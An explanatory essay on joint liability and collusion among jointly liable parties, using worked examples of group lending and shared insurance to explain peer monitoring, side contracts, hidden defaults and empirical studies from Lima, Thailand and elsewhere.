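# Collusion and side contracts among jointly liable parties

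## Joint liability and the private agreements it invites

Joint liability makes several parties responsible for one another's debts, losses or offences. Lenders use it with borrowers who have no collateral, and states have used it to collect taxes and catch thieves. One proposal would apply it to the companies that build the most capable AI systems, making the others pay the damages that a failed developer cannot. Joint liability is attractive because people who are liable for a neighbour's failure have a reason to prevent it. But once the failure has happened, they also have a reason to agree among themselves to hide it.

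In Russian history, both effects go by one name, *krugovaya poruka* (literally "circular surety"), which made a village answer as a whole for its taxes, army recruits and good order. According to Hosking (2018) in *The Global Encyclopaedia of Informality*, landlords or state officials imposed a sum on the whole community, which divided it among the households so that the largest or wealthiest paid the most. If one household fell behind, the others made up the difference, so villagers took a close interest in one another's conduct. They frowned on drunkenness, for instance, because a drinker worked less. Engelsberg Ideas' *The problem of power in Russia* attributes the state's reliance on village self-policing to poor communications, which kept officials from doing the work themselves. In medieval England, free males aged twelve and over similarly swore in groups of ten or twelve to keep the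 king's peace, and the authorities could fine the whole group if it failed to deliver a culprit.

The Russian government abolished the rule in 1903, but the habits persisted. In Soviet times, Hosking writes, members of a collective passed on orders from above and also covered up one another's transgressions. Party secretaries took trusted associates with them to each new post, and the group then protected its members from investigation. By the 2000s the term's meaning had almost completely reversed. Ledeneva (2007), in *Blat, Kompromat and Siloviki*, a study of informal practices in Russian business, defines it as "collusion which renders everyone guilty". She describes a country whose formal rules were so incoherent that everyone broke some of them, and the authorities could therefore find anyone guilty of something. Someone who informed on a colleague would presumably have worried that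 his own violations would be used against him.

This history does not prove that joint liability causes cover-ups, because the peasants were legally liable for one another, while the later officials were bound by shared guilt and patronage. Still, Hosking notes that communities under the older system of joint responsibility sometimes acted for higher authority and sometimes defended themselves against it.

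### Two firms and one insurer

Suppose two chemical firms, Alder and Birch, store solvents on neighbouring sites and buy cover from the same insurer. The insurer is the *principal*, because it sets the terms and bears the cost if the firms deceive it. In other settings, the principal may be a lender or a regulator. Alder and Birch are *members* of the liable group (economists say "agents"). They are under *joint liability* if Alder pays more when Birch has an accident, whether through a higher premium, a share of the damages or the loss of its own cover. In the lending version in Ghatak (2000), *Screening by the Company You Keep*, a borrower whose project succeeds repays *r* on her own loan, plus an extra *c* for each member of her group whose project has failed.

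Alder engages in *peer monitoring* if it starts to watch Birch's site and complains about what it sees because it would share the bill. A *side contract* is any private agreement between the two on what to do, what to tell the insurer and what to pay each other. It can be written or tacit, and the payment need not be money. *Group lending, local information and peer selection* (Ghatak, 1999) gives the example of villagers who pay one another in free labour, which a bank could not accept. *Regulatory Mechanism Design with Extortionary Collusion* (Mookherjee and Tsumagari, 2022) adds that the principal does not observe these agreements, which is what makes them troublesome.

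*Collusion* is the use of a side contract to raise the members' joint payoff at the principal's expense. If Alder and Birch agree to inspect each other's valves every month, they have a side contract, but it isn't collusion because it should benefit the insurer.

A rule of joint liability has to work around three problems the insurer faces. The insurer cannot see whether Birch maintains its valves, which economists call *hidden action*. When the insurer writes the policy, Birch knows that its tanks are corroded but the insurer does not, which is *hidden information*. And neither firm can pay more than it owns, or more than the law allows anyone to take from it. This third problem, *limited liability*, means that a penalty large enough to deter a firm may be too large to collect.

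### The case for peer monitoring

*Peer Monitoring and Credit Markets* (Stiglitz 1990) gave the classic argument for making neighbours liable for one another. Group members know things about each other that an outsider could learn only at great expense, if at all. Villagers see what a neighbour does with a loan, workers know which colleague is shirking, and relatives know what precautions a policyholder takes. They pick up most of this knowledge without effort, by living or working side by side. Joint liability gives them a reason to use it for the lender's benefit, which they would otherwise lack.

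In Stiglitz's model, each borrower can put a loan into a safe project or a risky one. The risky project pays more if it succeeds, but it succeeds less often and yields less on average. A borrower whose project fails repays nothing, so the risky project can benefit him at the lender's expense. The lender cannot see which project he chooses, so it protects itself by lending him less than he wants. Stiglitz's remedy is to have a neighbour cosign the loan. The neighbour agrees to pay the lender a set amount if the borrower defaults, unless the neighbour has defaulted too. In return, the borrower gets a lower interest rate and a larger loan.

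Suppose two neighbours each borrow 100 and owe 110, and each cares only about his average gain. Each can choose a safe project, which returns 160 nine times in ten, or a risky one, which returns 190 six times in ten. A failed project returns nothing, and the neighbours' projects succeed or fail independently. Each neighbour has cosigned the other's loan for 30.

| What the two borrowers choose | Average gain, each liable for himself | Average gain, each cosigning for the other |
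|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 45 each | 42.3 each |
| Both risky | 48 each | 40.8 each |
| One safe, one risky | 45 and 48 | 34.2 and 46.2 |

A borrower who is liable only for his own loan takes the risky project, because it is worth 48 to him and the safe one 45. The lender then gets back an average of 66 for every 100 it lent, which is too little to stay in business. If two borrowers cosign each other's loans, they do best as a pair by both choosing the safe project, and the lender collects 99 on each loan plus an average of 2.7 from the cosigner. A borrower who switches to the risky project alone still gains 3.9, but his neighbour loses 8.1. The neighbour can see the switch and has reason to stop it, so the lender gets this supervision without paying for it.

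Knowledge of this kind can also be useful before anyone borrows. In Ghatak's 2000 paper, borrowers are either safe or risky, cannot choose which, and know their neighbours' types. To a borrower with probability of success *p*, a partner with probability *p*′ is worth *cp*(*p*′ − *p*″) more than one with probability *p*″, because she pays for a partner's failure only when she herself succeeds. With the numbers above, a safe borrower loses 8.1 by accepting a risky partner in place of a safe one, which is more than the 5.4 a risky borrower gains from the opposite change. The risky borrower therefore cannot offer a large enough bribe, and borrowers pair with others of their own type. A bank that knows nobody's type can then offer a contract with more joint liability and less interest, which the safe pairs will prefer.

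Stiglitz acknowledged that joint liability moves risk from a bank, which can spread it over thousands of loans, to a neighbour who cannot. In his model, borrowers are still better off. His real-world example was the Grameen Bank of Bangladesh, which lent about seventy dollars at a time to self-formed groups of around five. He reported a default rate of about 2 per cent, against 60 to 70 per cent for some other lenders, and gave peer monitoring much of the credit. However, Ghatak cites a later estimate of 7.8 per cent, and in his 1999 paper he describes the evidence from different countries as mixed. The raw figures are good evidence that lending to groups without collateral can work, but weaker evidence that monitoring is the reason, because the borrowers may have been better chosen rather than better behaved.

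### The same knowledge turned on the principal

Ghatak notes in a footnote that joint liability uses local information for the bank's benefit without giving the bank that information. The lender in the example never learns which project anyone chose. It does well because the borrowers, who do know, have an incentive to choose well. An outsider who relies on peer monitoring therefore knows no more than before and is trusting that the monitors' incentives align with his own.

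Stiglitz's own paper includes a side contract. He first says that the lender would like each borrower to report a neighbour who takes the risky project, but he then assumes that the two borrowers will cooperate. They decide together which project to take and, if they take the risky one, agree not to report it. He thinks the agreement would hold, partly because of social sanctions and partly because anyone who informed would give his neighbour time to inform on him in turn. In the example above, the agreement does no harm because the cosigner's payment depends on a default, which the lender observes directly, and hiding the choice of project saves the borrowers nothing.

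Things are worse for a principal that depends on what the members tell it. Suppose Birch has a small leak that the insurer will never discover on its own, and the policy raises each firm's premium by 30 if the insurer learns of a leak at either site. The insurer offers Alder a reward for a *cross-report*, a statement by one member about another. Alder will turn down anything below 30, because reporting would raise its own premium by that much. If the firms have a side contract, Birch can pay Alder up to 30 of what it saves in return for silence, and Alder will turn down anything below 60.

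If Birch alone had to pay the full 60, it could still pay Alder enough to forgo any reward up to 60, so joint liability does not make a working side contract any stronger. It does change the incentives of firms that have no agreement. Alder would report Birch for a token reward under individual liability, but under joint liability it prefers silence even before Birch offers anything.

Economists usually credit Jean Tirole with bringing side contracts into the theory of organisations, in his 1986 paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*. A principal who designs contracts one person at a time checks that nobody gains by lying alone. Tirole considered a supervisor who reports to the principal on an agent, and asked whether the supervisor and agent might gain by agreeing on the report and sharing the proceeds. Mookherjee and Tsumagari describe that paper as the start of a literature that now covers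 procurement, regulation and the internal organisation of firms. They point out that most of this literature assumes a party can refuse a side contract without reprisal, so the two parties collude only when both gain. Their own model also allows extortion, so Alder could threaten Birch with a damaging report unless Birch pays.

Joint liability combines Tirole's two roles. Alder is a supervised firm and also, in effect, Birch's supervisor. Unlike an ordinary supervisor, Alder shares liability for whatever it reports.

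### Free riding, price fixing and capture

Collusion under joint liability is easy to confuse with some better-known problems, and the remedies differ.

Free riding, unlike collusion, needs no agreement. A firm that neglects its valves because its neighbour will bear part of the damage is free riding, and so is the borrower in the table who switches alone to the risky project. Free riding harms the other members as well as the principal, so they would like to stop it. Closer ties between members should reduce free riding, but they also make collusion easier.

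Price fixing harms customers. Alder and Birch could agree to charge more for solvents, and the insurer would lose nothing. Collusion against an insurer can leave the firms' customers unharmed unless a tank bursts.

In regulatory capture, a firm makes a deal with its inspector, who then misinforms the public body that sent him. Tirole's supervisor and agent are close to this case, and a principal can sometimes break up such a pair by changing the supervisor. Mookherjee and Tsumagari describe an experiment that Duflo and colleagues ran in India in 2009–10, in which some firms could no longer choose their own pollution auditors and were assigned them at random. The assigned auditors reported more pollution, and actual pollution fell. An insurer cannot simply do the same with Alder and Birch, because it relies on what neighbours know about each other, and no assigned stranger would know as much.

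### What members can agree on

Jointly liable members have to settle among themselves how much care to take, whether to admit a loss, and how risky to say they are.

An agreement on care can help or hurt the insurer. Alder and Birch may agree to hold each other to monthly inspections, or to skip them and split the savings. The insurer does not see which they choose, but over enough years it will get a fair idea from the number of accidents.

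Firms can choose whether to admit a loss only if they could hide it, as they could a slow leak but not an explosion. When they make that choice, the damage has already happened, and they are deciding who will pay for it.

The firms can first collude when they describe their own risk, before the insurer has set a premium or agreed to cover them. Each firm can say its tanks are sound and vouch for the other's. If accidents are frequent, the insurer will soon learn from the claims that the firms misled it. If accidents are rare and very large, the insurer may collect the wrong premium for decades and may not find out until a loss exceeds everything the firms own.

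## When agreements among members help the principal

An agreement among jointly liable members is most likely to suit the principal when it concerns how much care they take. Stiglitz's two cosigning neighbours, for instance, agreed on the safe project. Several economists concluded from models of this kind that a lender does better when its borrowers act together. Laffont and Rey (2003), in *Moral Hazard, Collusion and Group Lending*, dispute that. They agree that group loans can work even when the borrowers collude, but they attribute the lender's gain to something else.

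### Paying for effort the bank cannot see

Suppose two borrowers, Mina and Tara, each have a project worth 3 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. A borrower who works hard has a 0.8 chance of success, and one who slacks has a 0.5 chance. The time and trouble of working hard reduce her gain by 0.3. The projects succeed or fail independently. Neither borrower has any wealth, so each can pay the bank only if her own project succeeds, and each cares only about her average gain. The bank spends 1.8 to provide each loan, interest included. It sees whether a project succeeded but not whether the borrower worked hard.

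With hard work, a project is worth 2.4 on average. Subtracting 0.3 for the effort and 1.8 for the funds leaves a surplus of 0.3. Without hard work, the project is worth only 1.5, which is less than the bank spends, so the bank will lend only if it can get the borrower to work hard.

The lender cannot punish a borrower who has nothing, so it has to reward her instead. Suppose that when Mina succeeds, the lender lets her keep *w* and takes the rest. She gains 0.8*w* − 0.3 on average by working and 0.5*w* by slacking, so she will work only if *w* is at least 1. At *w* = 1, her average gain from working is 0.5, after subtracting 0.3 for her effort. She would have taken the loan for any gain above zero, and economists call the excess a *rent*. It equals her average gain from slacking, since she would still succeed half the time.

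The bank then keeps 2 when a project succeeds, or 1.6 on average, on a loan that cost it 1.8. It refuses to lend, although the project would have produced more than it cost. Competition between banks would not help, because no bank can recover 1.8 from an average repayment of 1.6.

By the same reasoning, if the bank rewards an event that is *k* times as likely when the borrower works as when she slacks, and work costs her *e*, it must leave her a rent of *e*/(*k* − 1). In Mina's case, *k* is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and the rent is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. To pay less, the bank must reward an event that depends more on effort.

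In this model, the bank gains nothing from joint liability if the borrowers know no more about each other than the bank does. Suppose the bank pays Mina only if both projects succeed, but neither borrower can see whether the other is working. If Tara works, Mina's effort raises the chance that both succeed from 0.4 to 0.64, again a factor of 1.6, so the bank must leave her the same rent of 0.5.

### Asking the partner

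Now suppose Mina and Tara live next door and can each see whether the other is working. If they have no side contract, the bank can get the work done without leaving either of them any rent.

After both have chosen how hard to work, but before the results are in, the bank asks Tara whether Mina worked. If Tara says yes, the bank pays Mina 0.3, which just covers her effort, and pays Tara nothing. If Tara says no, the bank pays Mina nothing and Tara 0.13, but Tara must pay the bank 0.20 if Mina's project succeeds.

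Tara's accusation is therefore a bet that Mina will fail. If Mina slacked, she succeeds half the time and Tara gains 0.03 on average. If Mina worked, she succeeds eight times in ten and Tara loses 0.03 on average. So Tara accuses Mina only when the accusation is true. Mina knows this, so she works. The bank asks Mina about Tara in the same way and keeps the whole surplus of 0.3 on each loan. A poor borrower can afford the bet because the bank can make the stakes as small as it likes.

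A side contract ruins the scheme. Mina and Tara agree that both will slack and that each will vouch for the other. Each collects 0.3 for work she did not do, and the bank loses 0.6 on each loan.

Once the borrowers collude, the bank can tell a hard-working pair from a lazy one only by their results, however cleverly it questions them. The pair can give the same answers whether they worked hard or slacked, so they will always give whichever answers bring them the most money in total.

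### Paying only when both succeed

The bank then has to treat Mina and Tara as one borrower with two projects, and look for the result that depends most on their joint effort. Both projects succeed 64 per cent of the time if both borrowers work and 25 per cent of the time if both slack, so a double success is 2.56 times as likely with effort. The bank should not reward a single success, which is less likely if both work (32 per cent) than if both slack (50 per cent).

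Laffont and Rey's bank therefore pays each borrower only when both projects succeed. With these numbers, the payment is about 0.77, the rent is 0.3/1.56, or about 0.19, and the bank makes a profit of about 0.11 on each loan. This is a harsh form of joint liability, because Mina hands over 2.23 and keeps 0.77 if both projects succeed, but hands over all 3 if only hers does.

Each gains about 0.19 on average if both work, after subtracting the cost of her effort, and about the same if both slack, so slightly more than 0.77 makes working the better choice. If only one works and they split the cost of her effort, they average about 0.16 each, so they have no reason to choose that arrangement.

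Neither borrower would work for this payment if she decided alone. If Tara is working, Mina's effort raises the chance of a double success by 0.24. That is worth about 0.18 to Mina, less than the 0.3 her effort costs her. But it is worth another 0.18 to Tara, so together they gain about 0.36, which is more than the cost. Because the borrowers decide together, the bank pays less for their work than it would if each decided separately.

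The borrowers still need a way to hold each other to the agreement. Laffont and Rey show that a well-meaning third party could enforce it without seeing any of their work. Suppose a village elder collects everything the bank pays out and asks each borrower about the other, using the same kind of small bet the bank would have used. He divides the money according to their answers, but keeps it if what they tell the bank departs from the agreement. This questioning works for him, though it failed for the bank, because the borrowers benefit from letting him enforce their agreement.

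| What the borrowers can see and do | Rent left to each borrower | Bank's profit per loan |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sees the other's effort | 0.50 | −0.20 (no loan) |
| Each sees the other's effort, and they collude | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Each sees the other's effort, and they do not collude | 0 | 0.30 |

### Shared information or collusion?

In Laffont and Rey's account, the bank gains from what borrowers know about each other, and collusion reduces that gain without eliminating it. The bank loses money when it lends to strangers, and earns 0.11 when it lends to neighbours who can see each other's work and make agreements about it. If the neighbours could see each other's work but made no agreements, the bank would earn 0.30.

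Laffont and Rey use "collude" for any joint decision, including a decision to work hard. The pair who work for 0.77 have a side contract, but it benefits the bank under that loan, so they are not colluding in the narrower sense of making an agreement at the principal's expense. Laffont and Rey say in a footnote that a bank making group loans might want to help its borrowers enforce their agreements.

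Their correction also depends on the bank being able to use the question-and-bet scheme when the borrowers are not colluding. Itoh (1991), in *Cooperation in Hierarchical Organizations*, had already considered this objection. He accepts that if the members shared information and made no side trades, a principal could do as well as if it saw everything. But he argues that effort is often hard to define in a contract, so a principal may be unable to tie payments to reports about it. People who work side by side can recognise effort and base an informal agreement on it.

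If Itoh is right about a particular case, the principal cannot get the outcome in the best row of the table. Borrowers who see each other's work but decide separately would still need a rent of 0.5, so a side contract that lowers it to 0.19 does help the bank. I expect many lenders are in this position, since few could draft a clause defining hard work on a farm or in a shop. For a lender that could draft one, the correction holds in full.

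### Insurance and shared luck

The borrowers in Laffont and Rey's model are risk-neutral, but most people dislike risk, so members of a jointly liable group also have reason to insure one another. Members of the Grameen Bank pledged to help any member in difficulty. In *Monitoring Agents with Other Agents* (1989, published 1990), Varian asks whether such promises benefit the principal.

His answer depends on what the members insure each other against. Suppose the insurer makes Alder pay the first part of any claim, so that Alder has a reason to look after its tanks. If Birch privately refunds half of that payment, Alder has less reason to take care. The insurer could have offered Alder the same protection and chose not to, so the private arrangement can only make the insurer worse off. Now suppose the two firms insure each other against something the insurer cannot observe, such as the illness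 of a key engineer. Each firm then faces less risk for any given accident record, so it will accept slightly worse terms, and the insurer gains.

*Coalitions, incentives, and risk sharing* (Itoh 1990, published in a journal in 1993) reaches a similar result for effort. If members cannot see each other's effort, private insurance between them never makes the principal better off. If they can see it perfectly and their luck is independent, the principal can obtain the same effort more cheaply when they have a side contract.

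The employer saves money because the workers share risk. Suppose two equally cautious workers each receive a bonus that depends on their own output. The employer then bases half of each worker's bonus on her own output and half on the other's. A worker deciding alone would now work less, because her effort earns her only half as much, but two workers deciding together still count the full bonus and work as hard as before. Each worker's pay now depends on two independent sources of luck, which partly cancel out. In Itoh's 1991 version of the model, this halves the compensation they need for bearing risk.

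If the workers' luck is not independent, the employer can also base their pay on how their results compare. Two farmers in one valley share the same weather, so a landlord can learn a lot by comparing their harvests. If he pays each farmer for doing better than the other, neither loses out in a drought. But this only works if they do not collude, because two farmers who agree to slack will look just as good by comparison as two who work.

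According to Itoh, Holmström and Milgrom (1990) found in *Regulating trade among agents* that the principal prefers members to make side contracts only if the correlation between their outcomes is below a certain level. Above that level, the principal prefers to prevent side contracts and pay members based on how their outcomes compare. For two identical members in Itoh's version of the model, that level is a correlation of 0.5. A lender whose borrowers all depend on one crop may therefore lose more from their agreements than one whose borrowers run unrelated businesses.

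### How well members must see each other

Neighbours rarely see each other's effort perfectly. Tara may know only that Mina's lamp was burning late, which suggests that Mina was working but doesn't prove it. Laffont and Rey show that the two can still coordinate what they tell the bank, so asking them remains useless. Coordinating their effort is harder, because their agreement now has to reward Mina based on imperfect evidence.

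The best evidence available to them is a success by Mina together with a good sign from Tara. If the good sign is *s* times as likely when Mina works, the two together are 1.6*s* times as likely, and Mina needs a rent of at least 0.3/(1.6*s* − 1). When *s* is 1.6 or more, this is no higher than the 0.19 she receives anyway, and the bank loses nothing from Tara's imperfect view. When *s* is 1.25, the rent reaches 0.3 and uses up the whole surplus, so the bank would not make the loan with any weaker sign. For example, if the sign is a lamp that burns late on 75 per cent of nights when Mina is working and 60 per cent when she is not, *s* is 1.25.

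Watching may also cost something, as it would if Alder had to send an engineer to look inside Birch's tanks. In Laffont and Rey's model, the bank has to raise the group payment to cover this cost. Group loans remain cheaper for the bank than individual ones as long as watching costs each borrower less than about 0.19. But because the surplus in the example is small, the bank breaks even only if watching costs no more than about 0.07, a little over a fifth of the cost of the work.

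The model also assumes that the bank directly observes whether each project succeeded. All the benefits of the group loan depend on this, because paying borrowers when both projects succeed is useless if they can fake the successes. An insurer has no such observable result to base payments on when a leak stays hidden or accidents are very rare.

### An experiment with market traders in Lima

Giné, Jakiela and colleagues (2010), in *Microfinance Games*, tested joint liability with people who resembled microfinance customers. Between July 2004 and February 2005, they set up a laboratory in Polvos Azules, a large consumer market in Lima, and recruited 493 owners and employees of small businesses there. The participants played 321 games in ten versions and earned between 10 and 20 soles (roughly three to six dollars), depending on how they did.

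In each round, a player received a loan of 100 points and chose between a safe project that always returned 200 and a risky one that returned 600 half the time and nothing otherwise. The researchers deducted the loan from the return of a successful project, and players could not use earlier winnings to repay. Under individual liability, the safe project therefore left a player with 100 points and the risky one with 250 on average, but the lender lost its money on half of the risky loans. Under joint liability, a player whose project succeeded also had to repay the loan of a partner whose project failed.

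| Choices of the two partners | Average payout per round | How often the lender recovers both loans |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 100 each | Always |
| One safe, one risky | 50 for the safe player, 250 for the risky one | Always |
| Both risky | 225 each | Three times in four |

In some versions, players learned nothing directly about their partner's choices. In others, they saw the partner's choice after each round but could not talk, or they sat side by side and talked freely, or they chose their own partners. Each version was run with and without a rule that shut defaulters out of later rounds.

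Joint liability made players take more risks when they could talk freely, but had little effect when they could not. Much of the change came from the most cautious players, who were more likely to choose the risky project if their partner was bolder. In the table, a cautious player who picks the safe project while her partner picks the risky one ends up with 100 points or nothing, depending on her partner's luck. She is already exposed to risk and gets none of the reward for it, which may be why she would choose the risky project too.

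This experiment does not directly test Laffont and Rey's loan. The players chose how much risk to take rather than how hard to work, and a player whose partner failed could still keep 400 points. The researchers also deliberately made the risky project more valuable, so partners who wanted the highest combined score would both choose it. There was therefore no particular reason to expect an agreement between partners to favour the lender. It is also hard to say how much of the effect came from agreements, because a cautious player could learn from talking what her partner was about to do.

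The lender still recovered more of its money under joint liability, because successful players had to pay for failed ones. Giné and colleagues point out that this cost fell most heavily on the most cautious players, who were most likely to have money left when a partner defaulted. Shutting defaulters out of later rounds reduced risk-taking and default under every kind of loan, including individual ones, so the lender did not need a group to encourage caution. When players could choose their own partners, the most cautious tended to pair up, as Ghatak's model predicts, and joint liability then increased risk-taking less.

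## Covering for one another's losses

In the Lima games, the researchers deducted a failed partner's debt directly from the successful player's return. A real lender has to collect the money from the successful borrower, who may refuse to pay. She may also help her partner hide the failure so that nobody asks her to cover the debt.

### When one default causes another

*Group Lending, Repayment Incentives and Social Collateral* (Besley and Coate, 1995) models how jointly liable borrowers decide whether to repay. The borrowers have the money but may choose to keep it, which is a serious problem where courts are slow. *On the Viability of Group Lending when Microfinance Meets the Market* (Arnold, Reeder and Steger, 2013), which reworks the model, cites a sample of 373 microfinance lenders in 74 countries, where enforcing a contract took 645 days on average. A lender facing such delays can still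 seize a few belongings, pester the borrower and damage her reputation. She repays only if this penalty would be worse than repaying, and the penalty is heavier when her project has done well.

Suppose Mina and Tara each owe 10, and both could repay. Mina's project has done well, so default would cost her 15. Tara's has done badly, and default would cost her only 4. If each is liable only for her own loan, Mina pays, Tara does not, and the lender collects 10.

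Now suppose the two are jointly liable for 20, and the lender penalises both unless it receives the full amount. Each first decides whether to contribute her 10. If only one is willing, she then chooses between paying the whole 20 and defaulting as well. Tara refuses because her penalty of 4 is smaller than her share of 10. Mina would have paid her own 10, but she would rather suffer a penalty of 15 than pay 20, so she defaults too and the lender collects nothing. If Mina's penalty were 25, she would pay the full 20.

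Mina and Tara have not colluded, since they have no agreement and have told no lies. The lender asked Mina for more than it could make her pay. It would have done better with a milder rule. If Mina had to cover only 4 of Tara's debt, she would owe 14 and pay it.

Joint liability matters in this model only when one of the borrowers would have defaulted on her own. If her partner's penalty is between 10 and 20, the lender loses the 10 that the partner would have paid. If it is above 20, the lender gains 10. Suppose each borrower's penalty is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum. Penalties above 20 are then more likely than penalties between 10 and 20 only if the maximum is more than 30. Arnold, Reeder and Steger (2009), in *Microfinance and markets*, give the general rule: joint liability raises repayment if the instalment is less than a third of the maximum penalty,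 and lowers it if the instalment is more. With a maximum penalty of 40, the share of loans repaid rises from 75 to 81 per cent. With a maximum of 24, it falls from 58 to 48 per cent.

Two borrowers who would each pay 10 but not 20 could also both default, because neither wants to pay if the other won't. Besley and Coate set this outcome aside because it leaves both worse off. Arnold and colleagues add that a borrower risks nothing by offering to contribute, since she can still withdraw if her partner refuses. Whether she can withdraw depends on the lender's procedure. If the lender kept her 10 and penalised her anyway, a rumour that her partner would not pay might stop her from paying.

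Joint default also harms borrowers more than individual default. A borrower with an individual loan of 10 never suffers a penalty above 10, because she would pay instead. A jointly liable borrower may suffer a penalty of up to 20. If the penalty is mostly harassment and disgrace, most of her loss benefits nobody. Arnold and colleagues show that competing lenders may therefore offer individual loans, because borrowers prefer them, even when group loans would have higher repayment rates and lower interest rates.

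The best real-world example of joint default may come from Zimbabwe. Arnold and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Bratton, who found that group loans there were repaid at a much higher rate than individual loans in good years, but at a lower rate after the drought of 1982–83. The model predicts this, because a drought leaves more groups with a member who will not pay and fewer with a member willing to pay for everyone. But Bratton's comparison is descriptive, and the groups may have differed from the individual borrowers in other ways, such as how much they depended on rain.

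A randomised study gives less support. Giné and Karlan followed the Green Bank in the Philippines as it converted a randomly chosen half of its group-lending centres on Leyte to individual liability. Arnold and colleagues report that repayment did not change. The good and bad effects of joint liability may have cancelled out, or both may have been small. Borrowers who were used to helping one another may also have continued to do so after the bank stopped requiring it.

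### Pressure, and agreements not to use it

Tara defaults because the lender's penalty is too small to deter her. Mina may be able to make default more costly. Suppose Mina can stop lending Tara tools and tell the village why, which would cost Tara another 7. Default would now cost Tara 11, so she repays her 10. Mina then owes only her own 10, which she was always willing to pay, and the lender collects 20.

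According to Arnold and colleagues, Besley and Coate found that group loans have the higher repayment rate if such sanctions are severe enough. Some evidence suggests that borrowers punish defaulters. Arnold and colleagues describe a 2007 study by Karlan in which members were three to six times as likely to report that friendship, trust or willingness to trade had worsened if a person who left their group had defaulted.

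But Mina and Tara can also agree not to use the sanction. If they both default, the lender's penalties cost Mina 15 and Tara 4, a total of 19, which is less than the 20 they owe. Mina loses 5 by defaulting, and Tara saves 6 as long as Mina does not punish her. Tara can therefore pay Mina 5.5 to default with her and keep quiet in the village. Each gains 0.5 and the lender loses 20. This is collusion, even though the lender can see that neither has paid.

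An agreement can help the lender if no sanction is available. Suppose default would cost Mina 17 and Tara 4. Mina will not pay 20 by herself, but together their penalties total 21, so the pair would rather pay. Tara can give Mina 3.5, and Mina can add the other 16.5.

| Mina's penalty (Tara's is always 4) | What the two can do to or for each other | What happens under joint liability | Lender collects |
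|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Nothing | Both default | 0 |
| 25 | Nothing | Mina pays for both | 20 |
| 15 | Mina can punish Tara | Each pays her own loan | 20 |
| 15 | Mina can punish Tara, but they can also make a deal | Both default, and Tara compensates Mina | 0 |
| 17 | They can make a deal | They pay together | 20 |

In every row, the lender would have collected 10 if each borrower had been liable only for her own loan. Borrowers who can make binding deals repay whenever the lender's penalties total more than the debt. Any pressure they could put on each other makes no difference, because they will agree not to use it when repaying would leave them worse off as a group than defaulting.

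### Repayment in Thai villages

*Using Repayment Data to Test Across Models of Joint Liability Lending* (Ahlin and Townsend, 2006) tests four models on data from Thai groups that borrowed from the Bank for Agriculture and Agricultural Cooperatives. The four are Stiglitz's model of neighbours who cosign, Ghatak's model of borrowers who choose their partners, Besley and Coate's model, and a model by Banerjee, Besley and Guinnane in which a cosigner watches the borrower and can punish her for taking risks.

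These theories differ on how cooperation affects repayment. Ahlin and Townsend define cooperation as the ability to commit, at no cost, to a plan that suits the whole group. In Stiglitz's model, cooperation raises repayment because it stops one partner from gambling at the other's expense. In the models with punishment, it can lower repayment because the members can agree not to punish one another harshly.

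Ahlin and Townsend measured cooperation by how much group members shared with one another, and sanctions by how likely the whole village was to refuse to lend to a defaulter. Repayment was worse in groups that shared more and better in villages with stronger sanctions. The table shows the same pattern, with the threat of punishment making Tara pay and a deal with Mina letting her avoid paying. Ahlin and Townsend conclude that social capital can "lower repayment and promote collusion".

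Hardship could explain the link between sharing and poor repayment without any agreement against the bank, because a family that has lost its harvest needs help from its neighbours and may also miss a payment. Another possible explanation is that groups of close relatives share a great deal and also differ from other groups in how they chose their members. The result on sanctions is a little easier to interpret, because it is harder to see why a fear of losing all credit would go with better repayment unless it made people pay. But villages with strong sanctions may also have had better-run groups.

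Besley and Coate's model also predicts that groups will repay worse when their members' incomes rise and fall together, because a bad year is then more likely to leave nobody willing to pay. In the Thai data, however, such groups repaid better. Ghatak's model can explain this. If partners tend to fail together, a borrower will rarely have to pay for her partner, which makes the loan more attractive to safe borrowers. No model fitted all the results for the whole sample. Besley and Coate's did best in the poorer north-east and Ghatak's in the wealthier central region. Ahlin and Townsend suggest that deliberate default may be a bigger problem where infrastructure is poor, and hidden risk a bigger problem in more developed areas.

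They also found worse repayment in groups with a larger share of landless members. They use that share to measure how much joint liability a group bears, presumably because members with land expect to pay for those without. But landless borrowers are also poorer, so groups with more of them might have repaid less under any liability rule.

It is easier to see in theory how heavier joint liability could have this effect. In the first example of cosigning, one partner succeeded while the other failed 9 per cent of the time if both chose safe projects and 24 per cent of the time if both chose risky ones, so cosigning cost the risky pair more and discouraged gambling. If safe projects succeeded six times in ten and risky ones three times in ten, the figures would be 24 per cent for the safe pair and 21 per cent for the risky pair, and cosigning would cost the safe pair more. Ahlin and Townsend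 show that in this second case, increasing borrowers' liability for their partners makes gambling more tempting unless the lender also cuts the interest rate.

Other studies that Arnold and colleagues cite found that groups repaid better when members lived closer together or had more similar cultures. These findings may not contradict the Thai results, because people who live close together can easily see and punish a default, while people who share a lot may find it easier to make deals. All of the Thai groups were jointly liable, so Ahlin and Townsend could study which groups repaid well but not whether the same borrowers would have repaid better with individual loans. They also warn that good repayment doesn't necessarily mean borrowers are better off, because people with weak ties may punish one another too harshly.

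### The quiet rescue

A lender can see a default, but if it relies on borrowers to report whether their projects succeeded, a pair may be able to hide a failure completely.

Suppose Mina and Tara each owe an instalment of 10 if their own project succeeds. If only Mina's succeeds, she also owes a surcharge of 14 for Tara's failure. Now suppose Mina's project succeeds and Tara's fails, leaving Tara with nothing. If they tell the truth, Mina pays 24. But Mina can give Tara 10, which Tara passes on to the lender as if her project had succeeded. Mina then pays 20, and the two can share the 4 they save. Mina can afford this because the loan was designed on the assumption that she could pay 24.

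Gangopadhyay, Ghatak and Lensink (2005), in *Joint Liability Lending and the Peer Selection Effect*, found this flaw in the loans that Ghatak proposed five years earlier to separate safe borrowers from risky ones. In the version of his model where safe and risky projects are worth the same on average, the surcharge for a safe pair must always be larger than the instalment.

Borrowers can save a lot by hiding a partner's failure. Suppose each loan costs the bank 100, safe borrowers succeed nine times in ten, and risky borrowers succeed six times in ten. Under Ghatak's formulas, a safe borrower must owe at most about 93 on her own loan and at least about 185 for a failed partner. At those limits, if one partner failed, the other would pay 278 if she reported it honestly and 185 if both claimed to have succeeded.

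Ghatak assumed that the bank could see for free whether a project succeeded, which would make the lie impossible. But he justified this assumption by supposing that the bank investigates only when a borrower reports failure. Gangopadhyay and colleagues point out that such a bank has no reason to investigate a pair who both claim to have succeeded.

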